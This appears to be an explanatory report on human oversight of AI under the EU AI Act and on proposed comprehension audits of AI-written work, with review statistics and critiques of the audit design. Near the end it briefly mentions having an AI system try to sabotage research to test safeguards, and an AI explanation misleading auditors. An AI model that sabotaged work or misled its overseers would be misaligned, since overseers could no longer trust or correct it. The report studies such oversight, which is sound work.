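As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments kept their wording and postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

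Training can help with some parts of Article 14 more than others. General warnings have done little to stop people following bad advice, so making overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much. Describing a system's typical failures has worked better, and the provider is well placed to write those descriptions because it has tested the system. Overseers can use their power to override the output well only if they can tell when it is wrong.

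Article 26 is vaguer and doesn't specify how much competence an overseer needs, in what, or how a deployer should show it. A hospital could point to a radiologist's years of experience, a certificate from an AI course, or her hit rate on planted errors, and these measures could rank radiologists differently. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists misjudged most of the cases where the AI rating was wrong. A deployer that relied on job titles alone would learn little about how well its overseers check AI output. Standards or guidance could clarify what competence the article requires, and how to show it, before it applies.

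The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent, trained people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. But both checkers see the system's proposed match, which may bias them towards the same wrong answer.

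### How a comprehension audit works

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems before their release, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But AI companies' staff are approving large amounts of AI-written code at this stage. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for this work. They know of no published safety regime for the most advanced AI that requires proof of human understanding before development can continue.

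An audit starts with a contribution, which is a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new way of training a model. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, even if AI agents wrote every line. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of hasty review. They study the code and records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.

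The meeting is an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. Team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display parts of their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The required depth depends on the topic.

| Required understanding | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions |
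| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does |

The limited tier allows for the fact that nobody fully understands large AI models. Team members don't have to know more about a model's inner workings than the rest of the field does. No single member has to know everything either, as long as somebody on the team can answer for each important aspect.

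The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The team then has to pause further development of the contribution, and the release of anything that depends on it, until it shows that it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release systems and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, and the results don't count in anyone's performance review.

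In one of the paper's invented examples, a team has built software that runs experiments and automatically promotes the model with the best score. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first with scores for tests it never took. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

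Bodkin and colleagues compare the audit with a thesis defence. In both, experts ask follow-up questions that people can't answer by reciting a memorised speech. But a doctoral candidate has usually written the thesis herself and has weeks to prepare, while the audited team may have delegated the writing and has to show what it understood when it approved the work. Thesis examiners also judge the quality of the research and can reject a badly flawed thesis that the candidate explains perfectly, whereas a comprehension audit tests only understanding.

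### Are reviewers paying less attention?

To find out whether human review is declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted the comments that human reviewers left on particular lines of those changes.

| Type of change | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 | Changes with a human review, early 2024 | Changes with a human review, June 2026 |
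|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 3.96 | 1.82 | 77–78% | 79% |
| Detected AI use | – | 1.44 | – | 71% |
| From accounts that submit in bulk | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 | 44–55% | 20% |

The fall in comments per line is large, but most of it comes from longer changes. The paper's monthly totals imply that the average reviewed change with no detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600. Comments per change fell much less than comments per line, from about 1.5 to 1.1. Reviewers may still be reading less carefully, since a longer change has room for more faults. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which reviewers would have little reason to comment on, and a reviewer can read every line without commenting.

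Much of the drop in reviews for bulk accounts, which each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, reflects which projects were in the sample. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the share of these accounts' changes with a human review fell only from about 49% to 44%. The researchers also did not check whether AI wrote the changes. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as hints about where to audit, not as measures of understanding, which seems right.

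### A minimum level of understanding

If understanding does decline, human approval might at some point become a formality. Lin and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Bodkin and colleagues, call the level of understanding below which this happens the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They propose testing people periodically without AI help and having institutions take corrective action when understanding falls too low. Bodkin and colleagues accept the principle but object that it lacks an audit procedure and a binding consequence for failure, and their own proposal is meant to supply both.

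Signal detection theory offers one precise definition of "empty" approval. If an overseer's d', her ability to distinguish correct from incorrect output, is zero, her approval provides no information about whether the output is correct. The students who judged proofs in the Seldens' study did no better than guessing until an interviewer made them think again, so careless reading, as well as lack of understanding, can reduce an overseer's d' to zero.

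Once oversight is better than nothing, it probably improves gradually, and no natural point marks where it becomes good enough. Someone would have to choose a pass mark, which should be higher for a system that controls drug doses than for one that drafts newsletters.

Bodkin and colleagues go further and argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. This claim is too strong, because an overseer can confirm some work they don't fully understand by using a bounded check, such as running a proof through a proof assistant.

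### Recording what the decision-maker doesn't understand

An executive who decides whether to release an AI system can't understand every detail. She usually relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. AI can now help write a safety case that looks coherent even if nobody understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that she keep a register of what she doesn't understand.

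For each item, the overseer records how well she understands it and whether her decision depends on understanding it. If she doesn't know how a safety test works internally but only the result matters to her decision, she can note the gap and move on. If she only partly understands an assumption that the whole argument rests on, she has to close the gap, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or not decide.

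This would help the person approving the AI's drug advice. She could record that her approval depends on the maximum dose, which she can't assess. She would then know to ask a pharmacist, and would be less likely to approve a dangerous dose even though she was no better at judging doses.

The weakness is that people can record only the gaps they notice, and the forecasters' ratings of their own expertise predicted their accuracy poorly. Barrett and colleagues suggest applying a fixed list of prompts to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence, which should reveal more gaps. They also leave open how to justify long chains of trust, as when a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

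The researchers tried the method for 12 weeks with a four-person team, using the example of an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Writing the statements led team members to admit gaps in an argument they had helped build. The team also changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more safeguards and evidence. The researchers devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case, but nobody took them, so the trial doesn't show that the statements can distinguish people who understand the case from people who only think they do.

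### Explaining work and finding its errors

In another invented example from the comprehension-audit paper, an engineer ran a set of tests twice because one score had swung by six points the first time. He reported the second run without finding out what had caused the swing, and admitted to the auditors that he couldn't justify leaving out the first. The team passed the audit despite the faulty work because it understood what it had done and could reason about the problem.

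Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate poor scientific judgement from lack of understanding, because they want a clear signal that understanding is being lost and don't want to give people a reason to hide mistakes. That is reasonable, but it means a pass is not evidence that the work is correct.

Explaining work and finding its errors are probably related skills, but we can't use Shen and Tamkin's quiz or the trials of self-explanation training to determine how many errors a team that passes an audit would catch.

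Auditors could test this by giving the team several short pieces of its own code, some with a planted error and some unaltered, and asking which are faulty. Only a few pieces would fit into 90 minutes, so the results would measure a whole department better than one team. Barrett and colleagues include a similar test, in which the decision-maker has to respond to a plausible but flawed AI output. Chan and colleagues, whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, propose having an AI system try to sabotage research to see whether a company's safeguards catch it, and the same exercise could test human reviewers.

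Auditors can also be misled. In the example of the unfinished runs, the fault came to light because an auditor asked to see the code. But auditors may use AI to prepare, and an AI explanation that misled the team could mislead them too, so that everyone would agree on the wrong answer. Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to be subject experts who can justify their findings from their own understanding, and they want a review board to watch for auditors who rely too heavily on AI, which puts auditors in much the same position as the people they examine.

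### Cost, gaming and the lack of trials

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of introducing the auditors to the company. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. A large AI company could easily afford this, and a paused release could cost it far more.

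The number of audits comes from a simple formula. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of contributions fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If 25% fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance. These figures assume that auditors always recognise a team that doesn't understand its work. If they recognise only half of such teams, the 99% falls to about 90%. Passing all 22 audits would still be compatible with about one contribution in eight failing.

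Teams might try to pass by cramming. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice leaves little time for this, that auditors can follow up on answers that sound rehearsed, and that people have less reason to cheat if a failure doesn't count against them personally. But a team with a release due next week still has a strong reason to pass.

They also hope that the prospect of an audit will make people check more carefully, and cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. This hope is in tension with the promise of no personal consequences. Having to explain their decisions to experts may be enough to make people feel accountable, but this would need to be tested in the audits.

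Outside auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. The proposed remedy is a legal requirement for audits by accredited outsiders whom the company can't choose. The authors point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

The largest gap is that nobody has yet tried the audits at an AI company, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. Their pilot would not pause any releases, so it couldn't show how teams behave when failing an audit has serious consequences. One of its criteria for success is that two auditors agree on at least 90% of their ratings, but this is a weak test if most teams pass, because two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree about 90% of the time.

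The paper concedes that if the pilot found no gaps in understanding, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the problem. To test the auditors against known answers, the company could include some engineers who had written their code by hand and others who had first seen it that morning, without telling the auditors which were which. If the auditors couldn't tell the two groups apart, the company would have no reason to trust their grades for anyone else.
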